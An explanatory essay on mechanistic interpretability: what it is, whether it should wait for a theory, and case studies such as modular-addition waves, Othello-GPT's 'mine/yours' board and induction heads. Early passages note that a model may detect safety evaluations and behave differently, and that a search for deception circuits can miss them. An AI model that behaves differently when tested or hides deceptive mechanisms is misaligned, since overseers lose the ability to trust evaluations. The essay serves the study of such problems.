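# Should mechanistic interpretability wait for a theory? Experiment, theory and the bet that neural networks can be understood

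## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what theory does it lack?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, which algorithms the network has learned. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared in public in a series of articles that researchers at OpenAI began in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier's answer. The usual comparison is to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which is a long string of machine instructions, although a network's algorithms come from training instead of a programmer.

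Researchers study these mechanisms out of curiosity, but also for safety. Developers design an AI system's training process but almost never know what mechanisms it produces. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hope that understanding those mechanisms will let people monitor a system for dangerous reasoning, edit its behaviour and predict what it will do in new situations. Tests of outputs alone can mislead because a model can detect a safety evaluation and behave differently during it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

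Researchers in the field have run many experiments without agreeing on what its basic objects are or when an explanation of a network is correct. People disagree about whether the field should have settled those questions first.

### From weights to an output

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The numbers that appear along the way are activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay put once training ends. A single hidden unit, or neuron, might compute

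a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are activations from the layer before, the w's are weights and b is a constant that training also sets. The step that replaces negative results with zero goes by the name ReLU. Without some bend of this kind, a whole stack of layers would collapse into one linear formula.

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between positions, and then a block of neurons called an MLP transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the position's list, so the list after any layer is the starting list plus everything the components have added so far. A final step converts the list after the last layer into a probability for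 every possible next token. Training starts with random weights. It repeatedly compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, so no engineer chooses the algorithm the model ends up using.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that experimenters can record every weight, activation and training update, and conclude that the obstacle to understanding a network is complexity rather than opacity. With the weights, you can run the calculation, but you still have to work out what procedure it follows, in terms a person can reason with, and how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Two networks can give identical answers on a test while one uses a sound general method and the other a brittle shortcut.

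Modular addition is arithmetic that wraps around, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, the Google DeepMind researcher describes taking apart a one-layer transformer that had learned to do such sums. He had every weight from the beginning but still had to discover the algorithm. The network represented each number as an angle, using sines and cosines, and combined the angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if necessary. Because a full rotation returns to the start, adding angles wraps around in the same way as the sums.

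### Neurons, features and circuits

The simplest hope is that each neuron stands for one thing. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. If raising or lowering that activation also pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things, it is fair to call this the neuron for blue.

In this example, blue is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah mentions detectors for curves, cars and floppy ears in image networks. A feature can sit in one neuron, or it can be a direction, meaning a particular weighted pattern across many neurons.

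Researchers turned to directions because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

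Superposition, the leading proposal for why this happens, holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features as arrows of length one in the plane of the two activations, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. A feature's reading is how far the activation points along its arrow (the dot product), with negative values replaced by zero. When only the first feature is present, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which are exactly right. When the first two features occur together, each reads ½ instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once. It also leaves no neuron with a single meaning, since each neuron's activation changes with at least two of the three features.

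The number of almost perpendicular directions rises exponentially with the number of neurons, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and some evidence raises doubts about the move away from studying neurons. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the learned dictionaries meant to replace them.

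A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In*, the first paper in the OpenAI series, describes a dog-head detector that an image network builds from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Another circuit, with more steps, helps language models predict repeated sequences. After the tokens A B C A B, a sensible guess for the next token is C, since C followed B last time. One attention head records at every position which token came just before, so the position that holds C also carries the information "preceded by B". A later head at the final B uses this record to find C and raise its probability. Researchers call this later head an induction head, and it depends on the earlier one.

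Two experimental tools recur throughout the field. The first is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. For example, they might record the activations on several thousand words, label each word as a noun or not, and train the classifier to predict the label. Success on new words shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

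A causal intervention goes after that second point by changing an activation and watching the output. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". The experimenter overwrites some of its activations with those from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and checks whether the answer moves from Paris to Rome. The effect of the overwritten component is then

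effect = M(normal run) − M(altered run)

where M is a score such as how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". A large effect means that the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The method has a blind spot for whatever the prompts share. A component that carries the fact that the answer must be a city will show no effect at all, because the overwriting replaces that fact with itself.

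### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, someone has to find the directions. The best-known instrument for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Bricken and colleagues write its central assumption as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x is the list of activations for one token and b is a fixed offset. Each d is a direction of length one from a learned dictionary, and each f(x) is a zero or positive coefficient that measures how strongly that direction is present. At the word "Paris", the sum might contain one direction for capital cities and another for French places, with thousands of other coefficients at zero. The autoencoder computes all the coefficients at once as f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where training sets the weights W and the constants c along with the dictionary.

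Write x̂ for the right-hand side of the approximation, the rebuilt activation. Training then minimises, on average over a very large number of activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

The squared term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the other term penalizes large coefficients, with a weight λ that the researcher picks. The second penalty is essential because, when the dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, many different sets of coefficients rebuild the same x, and only the preference for small coefficients selects among them. Researchers would rather limit the number of coefficients above zero, but that number changes in jumps and gives training no gradient to follow, so they penalize the size of the coefficients instead. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink every coefficient and stretch every direction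 to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Even with fixed lengths, the penalty pushes down the coefficients of features that are clearly present. Some later versions avoid this by keeping the k largest coefficients and setting the rest to zero.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation lists, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. The formula doesn't refer to meaning or to what the network does with x afterwards. The researchers looked for a score that would show whether an autoencoder was working, as error on held-out data does elsewhere in machine learning, but found none that satisfied them. They also declined to say whether models really consist of features or whether features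 are just a convenient description after the fact, though seeing similar features recur in different models inclined them towards the first view.

### Three things "theory" can mean

When people complain that the field lacks a theory, they may be asking for any of three different things.

One thing the field lacks is a standard of explanation, an account of what makes a description of a network correct. Researchers don't yet agree on what a "feature" is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits among the word's current meanings, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Bereska and Gavves call the notion elusive and the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it does not yet have what Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, the concepts, methods and standards that a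 science shares. They define features as units that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors, while Barez and colleagues require only a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. A direction that responds to every European capital, but turns out on closer study to split into one direction per city, could meet Barez and colleagues' definition and fail Bereska and Gavves's.

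Even if researchers agreed on a definition, they would still have to choose between rival descriptions of the same model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that sparse autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so the data underdetermine them. Causal abstraction is the most developed candidate for a standard. Roughly, it counts a proposed algorithm as a faithful simplification of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same consequences as changing the matching part of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as a necessary condition and cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who argue that it is not sufficient. The choice of standard affects even the field's best-known results. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some researchers accept only a complete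 causal path from input to output. By that standard, the induction head is only part of an explanation, since a full account would also cover how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern and how it gets from the retrieved token to its prediction.

A different kind of theory would predict how networks learn and represent things. Simon and colleagues argue that one is emerging and call it "learning mechanics". It would start from the rules of training and predict coarse statistics of the learning process, the internal representations and the final weights. Researchers would judge it by whether measurements matched its predictions. Simon and colleagues expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics does to biology. Researchers might use such a theory to work out, before examining a model, how many features to expect and whether to look for them as directions.

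Safety work also needs a way to connect a model's internals to properties such as deception. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit. The circuit may lie in the other 70%. The result is weaker still if the team searched a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the model itself, because the reconstruction can omit a mechanism that the model has. Even examining all of the computation would not be enough by itself, since features with harmless-looking labels can contribute to deceptive behaviour. Researchers would have to know what every form of deception looks like in activations before they could treat a failed search as evidence that a model isn't deceptive.

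Progress on one of these would not automatically bring progress on the others. Researchers could use a physics of training to predict the number of features in a model and still be unable to decide between two rival accounts of the same circuit. They could also confirm Nanda's account of modular addition against a rigorous standard of explanation without getting any better at recognising a lie.

Most of the gaps that Sharkey and colleagues identify are in the standard of explanation and the theory of representation. They find no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. They cannot say whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful, and they note that little work addresses how networks might compute with overlapping features, as opposed to storing them. Attempts to ground the field in the mathematics of causality have not produced an agreed set of units to intervene on.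 Existing theories of why networks generalise to new data either offer no mathematical object that interpretability researchers can easily use or have not been connected to their methods. Sharkey and colleagues still think progress is possible, because "even confused concepts can be pragmatically useful".

### Two questions that do not depend on each other

That remark addresses whether experiments should wait for a theory. A separate question is whether people can understand the internals of large networks at all with a reasonable amount of effort. A researcher can believe that only experiments will lead to a theory and still doubt that anyone will ever decode a large language model. Another can expect complete understanding once the mathematics is in place and regard most of today's experiments as wasted effort. Nanda addressed both questions when talking to The Inside View, saying that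 theorists err when they never check their ideas on real models and that the field has hardly begun to try to understand networks.

Whether a neural network can be understood depends on what counts as understanding it. Sharkey and colleagues mean knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Bereska and Gavves describe the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Both aims may be achievable for a network that does clock arithmetic. For a model with billions of weights, the practical aim could be achievable even if a complete specification is not, so someone who calls the project hopeless should say which aim they mean.

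Whether experiments should wait for theory depends on which theory is missing. A researcher can swap Italy's activations into a sentence about France and record what happens without a theory of learning. The lack of a standard of explanation is a bigger problem, because it affects what the researcher may conclude from the result. Without a theory connecting its results to deception, the experiment can still be good science, but it cannot support a claim that the model is safe.

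## Why distrust theory that has not been checked on real models?

People can develop theory without examining a model, and in 2023 Neel Nanda thought too many people in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, were doing that. His interviewer at The Inside View summarized his views as saying that all theory is "bullshit" without empirical evidence and that it is "dignified" to bet on mechanistic interpretability. Nanda replied that these were two different claims.

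Nanda's complaint about theory concerns people drawn to alignment by abstract arguments. They play with toy models, small networks trained on artificial tasks, and form elegant hypotheses about real ones, which then turn out to be false. Some of them write detailed research proposals that never include looking at the language models they care about. Nanda has some sympathy, since he finds real models messy, ugly and "cursed", but those are the models that alignment researchers need to understand.

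He was speaking off the cuff, so the argument needs some filling in. It seems to be this:

1. Training determines a network's algorithm, and the algorithms that suit a network are often not the ones a person would think of.
2. Before anyone looks inside, then, several hypotheses will fit the known facts, and elegance is a poor way to choose among them.
3. A toy model cannot settle the choice by itself, because its designer may have left out whatever makes real models different.
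4. Alignment researchers need true beliefs about real models.
5. They should therefore put little trust in a hypothesis about real models until someone has tested it on them.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is an empirical claim. Nanda gives no examples of elegant hypotheses that failed, so the evidence has to come from networks that people have reverse-engineered. The conclusion is also about what to believe, not what to work on. Nanda would have predicted that a well-known toy-model study of superposition was too far from real models to work, but he now counts it among his favourite papers.

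He describes three modes of research. Sometimes he starts from a guess, works out what else it would imply, and tries to confirm it. When that goes suspiciously well, he tries to disprove the guess instead. When he is confused, he plots things and investigates whatever looks odd, which he calls gaining surface area. This last mode has been the most productive for him, but he doesn't recommend experimenting without ideas. He thinks someone with no expectations will find it hard to notice a surprise, so he likes to have at least two hypotheses in mind while suspecting that they are all wrong.

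### A network that adds with angles

The algorithm Nanda is most confident he has found is the one for modular addition, or clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks like this one quickly get every training example right while failing on all other pairs. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, they become almost perfect on the pairs they have never seen, a behaviour known as grokking.

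The algorithm is easier to follow with a modulus of p = 5. Take 3 + 4, which should give 2. Let w be 2π/5, or 72 degrees, so that 3 becomes an angle of 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4. It gets the cosine and sine of the combined angle from products of these:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

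sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Here they come to −0.81 and 0.59, which belong to an angle of 144 degrees, or twice 72. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

The scores for c = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. A cosine reaches 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the score peaks where c equals a + b modulo p.

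With p = 113, a single wave is not enough. If w is 2π/113, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998, which is nearly a tie. The network gets around this by adding waves of several frequencies, w = 2πk/113. In the model the team studied most closely, k took the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five waves count equally, their total is 5 at the right answer, where each equals 1. One step away they no longer line up, and the total drops to about −2.

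The tiny network can do this much trigonometry because, as Nanda explained to The Inside View, it only ever receives 113 different numbers. It can keep the 113 values of each wave in a lookup table.

He also said that he had not expected to find anything like this. His co-author Tom Lieberum found an early clue when he noticed that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. The team then checked the proposed algorithm part by part. The lookup table had only six frequencies of non-negligible size, and later parts of the network used five of them. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost all of the map from the MLP neurons to the answer scores. The formulas above explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations along those directions.

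A good fit can be a coincidence, so the interventions are stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions and removed the rest of the neurons' activity, the network's loss (the error that training minimises) fell by half. When they removed only the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores badly hurt performance, whereas deleting all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70%. A wrong account of the algorithm is unlikely to improve the network so much when substituted for parts of it.

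Knowing the algorithm also helped to explain grokking. The team went back through training and measured how well the network did on its training examples with the five frequencies removed. Its performance on this test began to worsen after about 1,400 passes, which means it was already moving to the angle method while its answers on new pairs were still poor. Those answers improved only after about 9,400 passes, as the network lost what it had memorised. The apparently sudden jump had been building up for thousands of passes. The team still could not predict when it would come, and they called for more theory and more practice to fill that gap.

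Old mathematics shows that the angle method would work, but not that training would find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that waves suit the task because moving a fixed number of steps around the clock multiplies each wave by a fixed factor, so a few waves can replace the whole addition table. Two years after the discovery, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still described the emergence of these waves as lacking a precise theoretical explanation, and offered one for a simplified two-layer network. Meanwhile, experimenters kept finding the pattern. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), it appeared in every training run from a random start. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of sines and cosines in an image generator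 that does modular arithmetic with pictures.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) traces a complication to a 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues. They called the method above the "clock" and proposed a rival, the "pizza", in which a network adds the two points on the circle as arrows instead of multiplying their coordinates. In the example, the arrows at 216 and 288 degrees add up to an arrow at 252 degrees, halfway between them. Its direction is enough to find the answer, because doubling 252 gives 144 plus a full turn. But its length depends on how far apart a and b are.

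The two methods are easy to confuse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial pizza scores, and that the pizza formula does equally well on artificial clock scores. Nanda and colleagues had the interventions as well as a formula that explained 95% of the variance in their network's scores, but a researcher with only a good fit could pick the wrong circuit. Nobody would have thought to test for the difference before someone had thought of the pizza method. Zhong and colleagues do so by holding the gap between a and b fixed and measuring how much the right answer's score still varies. In their clock network 85% of the variation remained, against 17% in their pizza network.

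### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the line to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves, using lists of moves from random legal games. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations.

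Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, did badly at telling black, white and empty squares apart. A non-linear probe, which is a small neural network, did very well. When the researchers edited the activations until this probe decoded a different board, the model switched to moves that were legal on the new board. They concluded that the model tracked the board but stored it non-linearly. If they were right, interpretability researchers could not count on finding features as directions.

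Nanda doubted it, and in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* he describes spending about 20 hours with the model over a weekend. While looking for neurons he could interpret, he noticed some that were active on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 when black was to play, and to the opposite colours when white was to play. In both cases the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the one on E2 to the player about to move, so the model was tracking whose disc it was rather than its colour.

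That would explain why the linear probes had failed. Suppose the reading along some direction is +1 when a square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no fixed weighting of the reading can identify black discs. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining the reading with whose turn it is, and Nanda suspects that the original probe had learned to do this.

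Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, put the idea to a systematic test. These are the accuracies they give, taking the best layer for each probe:

| Method | Labels | Squares correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | mine, yours, empty | 37% |
| Always guess the likeliest state | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
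| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

They also edited the board by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. Without this change, the model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors across 1,000 test positions, judged against the edited board. Adding the direction reduced this to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from the older, more complicated editing method. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), reports the same representation and finds that the probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of the model.

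This is good evidence for the first premise of Nanda's argument. A person writing an Othello program would record each piece as black or white and update the board after each move. A transformer has to work out the board at every move in parallel, and this one predicts moves for both sides, so labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" suits it better.

But the case also shows that looking at a real network is not enough. Li and colleagues ran a control on an untrained network and backed up their probes with interventions. They still drew the wrong conclusion about how the model stored the board, because they had probed for black and white pieces. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". More data with the same labels would not have removed it.

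Theory helped here. Nanda already believed that networks probably represent features as directions, which gave him a reason to suspect the labels when the linear probes failed. Chris Olah went further and, according to Nanda, predicted that the non-linear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, expected a truly non-linear representation. The experiment settled the disagreement in Olah's favour.

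Measurement can't settle every question about representation. Nanda and colleagues imagine finding a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects, in a network that computes gravity. You could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, and measuring the neuron more carefully won't tell you which description to prefer.

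Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. The board should appear first if the model works it out and then uses it to choose moves. Editing the board still changes the predictions late in the game, so the model hasn't stopped using it. They suspect that a simpler circuit runs alongside the board circuit when few empty squares remain.

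### From two layers to 70 billion parameters

Neither of these networks is a language model. Nanda wrote that his work on grokking was "just not very relevant to LLMs", though *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites later reports of similar waves in large language models that do arithmetic. If his argument ruled out everything learned from small networks, it would also rule out his own best examples.

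Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, show that a finding from a small model can hold in larger ones. Researchers at Anthropic discovered them in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then looked for them in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers fed each model a random string of tokens twice and checked whether any head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time, and made that token more likely. A model can't have memorised a random string, so it has to look back at the first copy to predict the second. Every model with more than one layer developed such heads. Nanda told The Inside View that he later found them in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

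The heads appear early in training, in the same short window in which models suddenly get better at using earlier text to predict later text. That could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues used the mechanism to make a prediction. In an ordinary transformer, an induction head needs an earlier layer to record which token came before each position. The team changed the architecture so that one layer would do. Attention works by comparing a query from the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and they let every head mix each key with the one before it:

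new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where training sets s somewhere between 0 and 1. If induction heads were behind the improvement, one-layer models should now show it too, and deeper models should show it sooner. Both predictions came true.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed the bolder hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When they removed the heads from small models without MLPs, nearly all of this ability disappeared. They had only correlations for their largest models, and they warned against extrapolating to these from much smaller ones.

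The warning was justified. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They used a different and more common measure of in-context learning, testing whether a model can pick up a task from ten examples in its prompt. This ability depended mainly on "function vector" heads, whose output carries a compact encoding of the task. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as the researchers kept the best function vector heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so a study of small models alone could easily have missed the difference.

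Induction heads still matter for what Olsson and colleagues measured, at least in Yin and Steinhardt's models above 345 million parameters. They can also be essential for narrower tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial sequences, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. So the toy model was right about the mechanism but a poor guide to how much large models rely on it to learn from examples.

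### Which theories does the argument count against?

Nanda judges a research project by whether feedback from reality can surprise the researcher. Work on toy models can meet this standard. He wants a toy model either to help investigate a specific question about language models or to resemble them closely enough that studying it should teach something general. A two-layer transformer trained on ordinary text is a good candidate. He thought Othello-GPT was a plausible candidate, though he expected it to be misleading in some ways.

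The argument is therefore strongest against claims about what real networks contain that are supported only by their elegance or by a toy model designed to show the effect. It also applies to experimenters. Someone who assumes that a circuit plays the same role in a model a hundred times larger is relying on an unchecked theory, however many experiments they have run on the small model.

The argument against unchecked theory does not apply to mathematics itself. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove that when a simplified transformer learns a minimal version of the induction task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of their possible values. They also find that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length. The proof holds however large language models behave. Only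 the claim that they learn in the same way needs checking, and experimenters can measure the growth rate to help check it. The argument also does not apply to the "learning mechanics" that Simon and colleagues hope for, because that theory would be judged by measurement.

A standard of explanation is different again, because it makes no prediction about any particular network. You cannot learn from examining a model how close a fit must be, or whether distance or squared distance is the natural quantity. Nanda's argument is not a reason to postpone these questions, and his own examples suggest that experimenters face them early.

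The argument is hardest to apply to AI systems that don't exist yet, which are often the ones alignment theorists worry about. Theorists can't check their ideas on those systems, so at most the argument implies that they should treat their conclusions as tentative and test whatever parts they can on current models. Nanda does some of this theorising himself. He told The Inside View that models would eventually use concepts as far beyond us as the physics of the 22nd century, and that interpretability would then be in serious trouble, which he couldn't check on the models of 2023.

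## Do sciences need a theory before they experiment?

Nanda argues that theorists should check their ideas on real models. That leaves open whether experimenters can make progress before they have a theory to check, and people on both sides of that question appeal to the history of science. They usually borrow their vocabulary from Thomas Kuhn, whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gave the word "paradigm" its modern sense.

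In Kuhn's account, a new field begins without agreement on any theory or body of facts. Eventually most researchers adopt a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards, and use it to solve puzzles. Kuhn called this normal science. Some puzzles remain unsolved, and when enough of these anomalies accumulate, the field enters a crisis in which people argue about its foundations and try radical alternatives. If one alternative handles the anomalies better, researchers gradually adopt it and normal science resumes.

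Kuhn's example of the first stage was the study of electricity in the early 1700s, when nearly every leading experimenter had a different idea of what electricity was. They still made important discoveries. Stephen Gray showed that electricity could travel along a thread, and Charles Du Fay distinguished two kinds, each of which repelled itself and attracted the other. Benjamin Franklin's theory, which later gave the field a common framework, had to account for results like these. In Kuhn's account, paradigms come from the work of such experimenters, so he gives no support to the idea that they should stop until a paradigm arrives. But he does give a reason to expect some wasted work, because without a paradigm almost any fact may look relevant, and researchers can spend years on some that aren't.

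### Does interpretability have a paradigm?

Bereska and Gavves, among others, call the field pre-paradigmatic. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited a paradigm, taking nearly all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of networks of simple units as models of thought. People in those fields already held that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons.

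Interpretability and neuroscience also use similar methods. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied neurons in the visual system by looking for the stimuli that excited them, much as interpretability researchers collect the inputs that most activate an artificial neuron. Deleting part of a network corresponds to burning or cooling brain tissue. The two fields also have similar standards for a publishable result. One team reported a human neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and another reported an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump.

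Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees two "waves", or smaller paradigms. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, some machine learning researchers doubted that networks had any interpretable structure, so finding some was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons brought that wave to a crisis, though neuroscientists had studied similar neurons for years as examples of mixed selectivity. The second wave began in 2022, when a study of toy models made superposition the favoured explanation for polysemantic neurons. Researchers soon adopted sparse autoencoders as the tool for undoing superposition.

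He thinks the second wave is now also in crisis. Besides the missing definition of a feature, he points out that small dictionaries miss features, while the features in large ones often break up into others. The field also has no settled account of what it means for one representation to span several layers. In his view, disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks finally brought on the crisis.

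People who say the field lacks good paradigms can accept all of this history. They apply a stricter test, which requires a good paradigm to tell researchers what to expect before they look and to help them agree on what a surprise means. For example, the idea that models represent features as directions doesn't help a researcher work out why a linear probe failed. The labels may be wrong, there may be too little data, or the feature may not be a direction. Researchers had this problem with Othello-GPT until Nanda noticed what the neurons were tracking. The idea also has exceptions, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and nobody has a general way to predict where they will occur.

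Superposition has a similar weakness. It explains why neurons are polysemantic, but so does the simpler hypothesis that features don't line up with individual neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons might store only two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). The first neuron's activation rises with both features, even though they are orthogonal and the layer has a dimension for each. Polysemantic neurons therefore can't show that a model has more features than neurons.

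The two diagnoses lead to slightly different advice. Someone who thinks the existing ideas are too weak will look for clear counterexamples and test rival explanations before building more tools on those ideas. Someone who accepts Sharkey's history will also ask whether neuroscientists have already seen the same anomaly, and will question what mechanistic interpretability inherited from neuroscience.

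Sharkey's own candidate for a way forward, parameter decomposition, departs from the usual habit of studying activations. It splits the network's full list of weights, θ, into parts that add up to the original:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The method looks for the simplest possible parts, with as few as possible needed for any one input. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove that part without changing the output on inputs that don't use the fact. Sharkey would call such parts mechanisms and define a feature as a property of the input that activates one. In a reply to the post, Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in this passage to argue that the change was smaller than it looked. Sharkey answered that he had not called it a new paradigm, or even a third wave, though he expects it to make terms such as "feature" less confusing.

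Shai also asked what difference the label "pre-paradigmatic" makes to what researchers should do. Sharkey wasn't sure it made any. He thought knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount. He also granted that the label fits if you see interpretability as a branch of machine learning. On that evidence, the argument over the label can't settle whether experiments should wait, and both camps want experiments that test the field's assumptions.

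### Experiments with no theory to test

Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, describes exploratory experimentation, which researchers typically turn to when they have no theory or even no suitable concepts. They vary the conditions systematically to find out which ones matter, and they develop concepts as they go. Philosophers of science, however, long wrote as if experimenters mainly tested theories.

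Ribe and Steinle (2002), in *Exploratory Experimentation*, contrast Isaac Newton's work on colour with that of the poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe. Newton already suspected that light consisted of particles and designed his experiments around that idea. Goethe looked at pictures through a prism and varied their shape, size, colour and orientation. An irregular black-and-white pattern showed coloured fringes in no obvious order, but simpler patterns led him to a rule about single boundaries. With the prism's refracting angle held downward, a boundary parallel to its axis showed red and yellow if the white lay below the black, and blue and violet if it lay above. He could then build up more complicated cases from single boundaries. For example, a narrow white bar on black has one boundary of each sort, and where the yellow and blue fringes meet they make green, which completes the familiar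 spectrum.

Goethe found a reliable rule by varying his experiments systematically, but he wrongly rejected Newton's conclusion that white light is a mixture of colours. A mixture explains the fringes, because the prism shifts each colour's image of the boundary by a different amount. An interpretability researcher who has found that a neuron reliably responds to something could likewise be wrong about what produces the response.

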